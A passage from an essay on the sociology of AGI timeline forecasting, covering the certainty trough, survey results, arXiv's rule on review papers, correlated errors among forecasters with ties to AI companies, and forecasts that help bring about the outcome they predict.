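|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the knowledge | Guidance engineers | Lower | Researchers who train and test models |
| Relies on it and is committed to the programme | Officials and officers in the programme | High | AI forecasters, company executives |
| Rejects the programme or backs an alternative | Supporters of bombers, critics | Lowest | Sceptical academics, activists |

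If the idea applies to AI, forecasters should be more certain than the researchers whose results they use. Certainty here means giving a narrow range of dates or a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent. A person can be as certain that AGI is a century away as that it is close.

Field's survey allows a crude test of the trough. Respondents rated nine statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Across the nine statements, safety researchers' mean answers were an average of 1.1 points from neutral, compared with 0.5 for industry and 0.4 for academics. That fits the trough if safety researchers stand in for forecasters. But a group's mean can also be close to neutral because its members are certain but disagree. The survey also included only about seven safety researchers.

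Professional forecasters' work fits less well. Lifland gave a very wide range for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, and he and his colleagues have published corrections to their model. They produce knowledge about timelines, and they show the doubts that MacKenzie would expect from producers. If forecasters are producers, the trough should contain people who repeat their dates without having seen the assumptions behind them. The people who passed on Hassabis's prediction in 2018 without being able to explain it may be an example.

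Company executives are another difficulty for the theory. Some of them expect AGI within a few years, which conflicts with the theory if they count as producers but fits it if they count as managers who rely on their engineers' results. The theory needs a clearer rule for who counts as a producer. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a similar problem in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modellers, who both produce and use their models' results. She found that they could become too attached to those results, so working closely with the models did not always make them doubt the results.

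A proper test would be to ask researchers, forecasters and readers of forecasts for ranges on the same short-term questions, then compare how wide the ranges were and how often they contained the correct answer. The LEAP panel already puts the same questions to computer scientists, other experts and the public, so its organisers could run this test without recruiting anyone new.

### Signs that the gap is narrowing

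AI forecasting now appears more often in scientific journals and conference proceedings. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2023. A 2022 study of trends in training computation, by researchers who helped found Epoch AI, appeared at a neural network conference. In 2024, ICML accepted a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers for defining levels of AGI. Such papers more often study the inputs to a timeline forecast than predict the date itself, but they bring forecasters' questions to machine learning reviewers.

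People are also moving between the two fields. Computer scientists and company staff answer LEAP's questions alongside economists and superforecasters, so they now make forecasts that others will score. Saphra says academia has plenty of students who want to work on safety, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

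The clearest contrast with the AAAI panel is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026. Its authors include academics and scientists at AI companies, and they take seriously the scenario that leading researchers doubted in 2009. Writing about a possibility is a weaker commitment than forecasting it, and researchers who find the subject pointless would not have joined. But the paper suggests that machine learning researchers can now discuss the scenario without much risk to their reputations.

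Other divisions have lasted, including the one between AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in both fields, who said that the fields share goals but have trouble finding the right people and knowledge in each other's networks. Some liked new conferences that bring the fields together but thought that safety still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". If forecasting follows the same pattern, shared meetings may bring in only the researchers already closest to the forecasters.

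### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

A change at arXiv could move forecasting closer to machine learning research or further from it. On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Workshop review generally does not count. Moderators had been receiving too many of these papers, which language models had made easy to produce.

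The rule does not cover original research, so forecasters can still post a survey, a benchmark or a new model of AI progress without prior review. It does cover papers that summarise other people's forecasts and essays that argue for or against early timelines. The rule has not kept all such work off arXiv, which hosts the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, a paper that largely summarises existing forecasts by others.

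Authors whose papers the rule does exclude have two main options. They can submit to a venue that reviews position papers, such as ICML, and get comments from machine learning researchers. Or they can post on a forum or their own website, which is quicker, but fewer machine learning researchers will come across the work. Many forecasters already publish this second way.

Nobody appears to have counted how many forecasting papers the rule has affected. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) compares review papers with other papers on arXiv, using samples of up to 500 a month from each branch of computer science. The samples end in 2025, at most two months after the announcement, which is too soon to tell whether forecasting reviews have become rarer. A similar sample from later months could show this.

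### Shared networks and shared errors

Closer contact could also make forecasts worse if it leads everyone to make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. METR, whose time horizons are used in several forecasts, has such ties. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area also have close friends or partners at an AI company.

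These ties help forecasters make better-informed judgements because they learn how the systems are developing. But a forecaster may also hear the same optimistic view from a company's public statements, its staff and her own colleagues, and treat it as three separate pieces of evidence. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is typical, forecasters who depend on company sources will tend to hear good news before bad.

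Sarma and colleagues do not fully apply their own warning in the RAND review. They also argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computation-based models, which they call independent methods. But people who answer surveys or trade on prediction markets may have read the models. If the errors of three methods have an average correlation of 0.5, the three are equivalent to only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent methods. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation.

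People in the same networks still disagree, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines. Groups without close ties can also make the same mistake. Before METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, economists and machine learning experts were too optimistic by almost the same amount. Economists are unlikely to have got their forecast from friends at AI companies, so both groups may have relied on the same public reports.

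Incentives conflict too. A company that is raising money benefits if investors expect AGI soon, and predicting an early date can bring a forecaster attention and grants. But forecasters also want to be right. Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, even though the earlier date had helped make him famous.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of advanced AI can affect when the technology arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this effect to Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry adopted the trend as a planning target, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind the trend would lose to its competitors. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and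 talent that speed up development, but it can also lead governments to slow development down.

A simple model shows how this affects a forecaster's record. Suppose that AGI would arrive in year *B* if nobody published a forecast, and that an influential forecast names year *F*. If *k* is the share of the difference that the forecast itself brings about, then:

Arrival = *B* − *k* × (*B* − *F*)

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 without the forecast (*B*), the forecast date is 2035 (*F*), and the forecast closes 40% of the gap between them (*k* = 0.4). AGI then arrives in 2041, so the forecast is off by six years instead of ten. If *k* were 1, the forecast would cause AGI to arrive in 2035. If the forecast led to strict regulation, *k* would be negative and the error would grow. These numbers are invented, and *k* may be close to zero for most forecasts, but the example shows that an accurate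 date would not prove that the forecaster had understood the technology.

The same effect makes investment harder to use as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate capital spending as a highly robust signal because investors have money at stake, but some investors have read the forecasts. If a forecast persuades investors to build data centres, and forecasters then cite the data centres as a reason to expect AGI soon, they are counting the original argument twice.

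Sarma and colleagues suggest independent checks on influential models. They also suggest bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that the current forecasters share. These experts would have fewer ties to the companies but would still need the companies' private data to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research.
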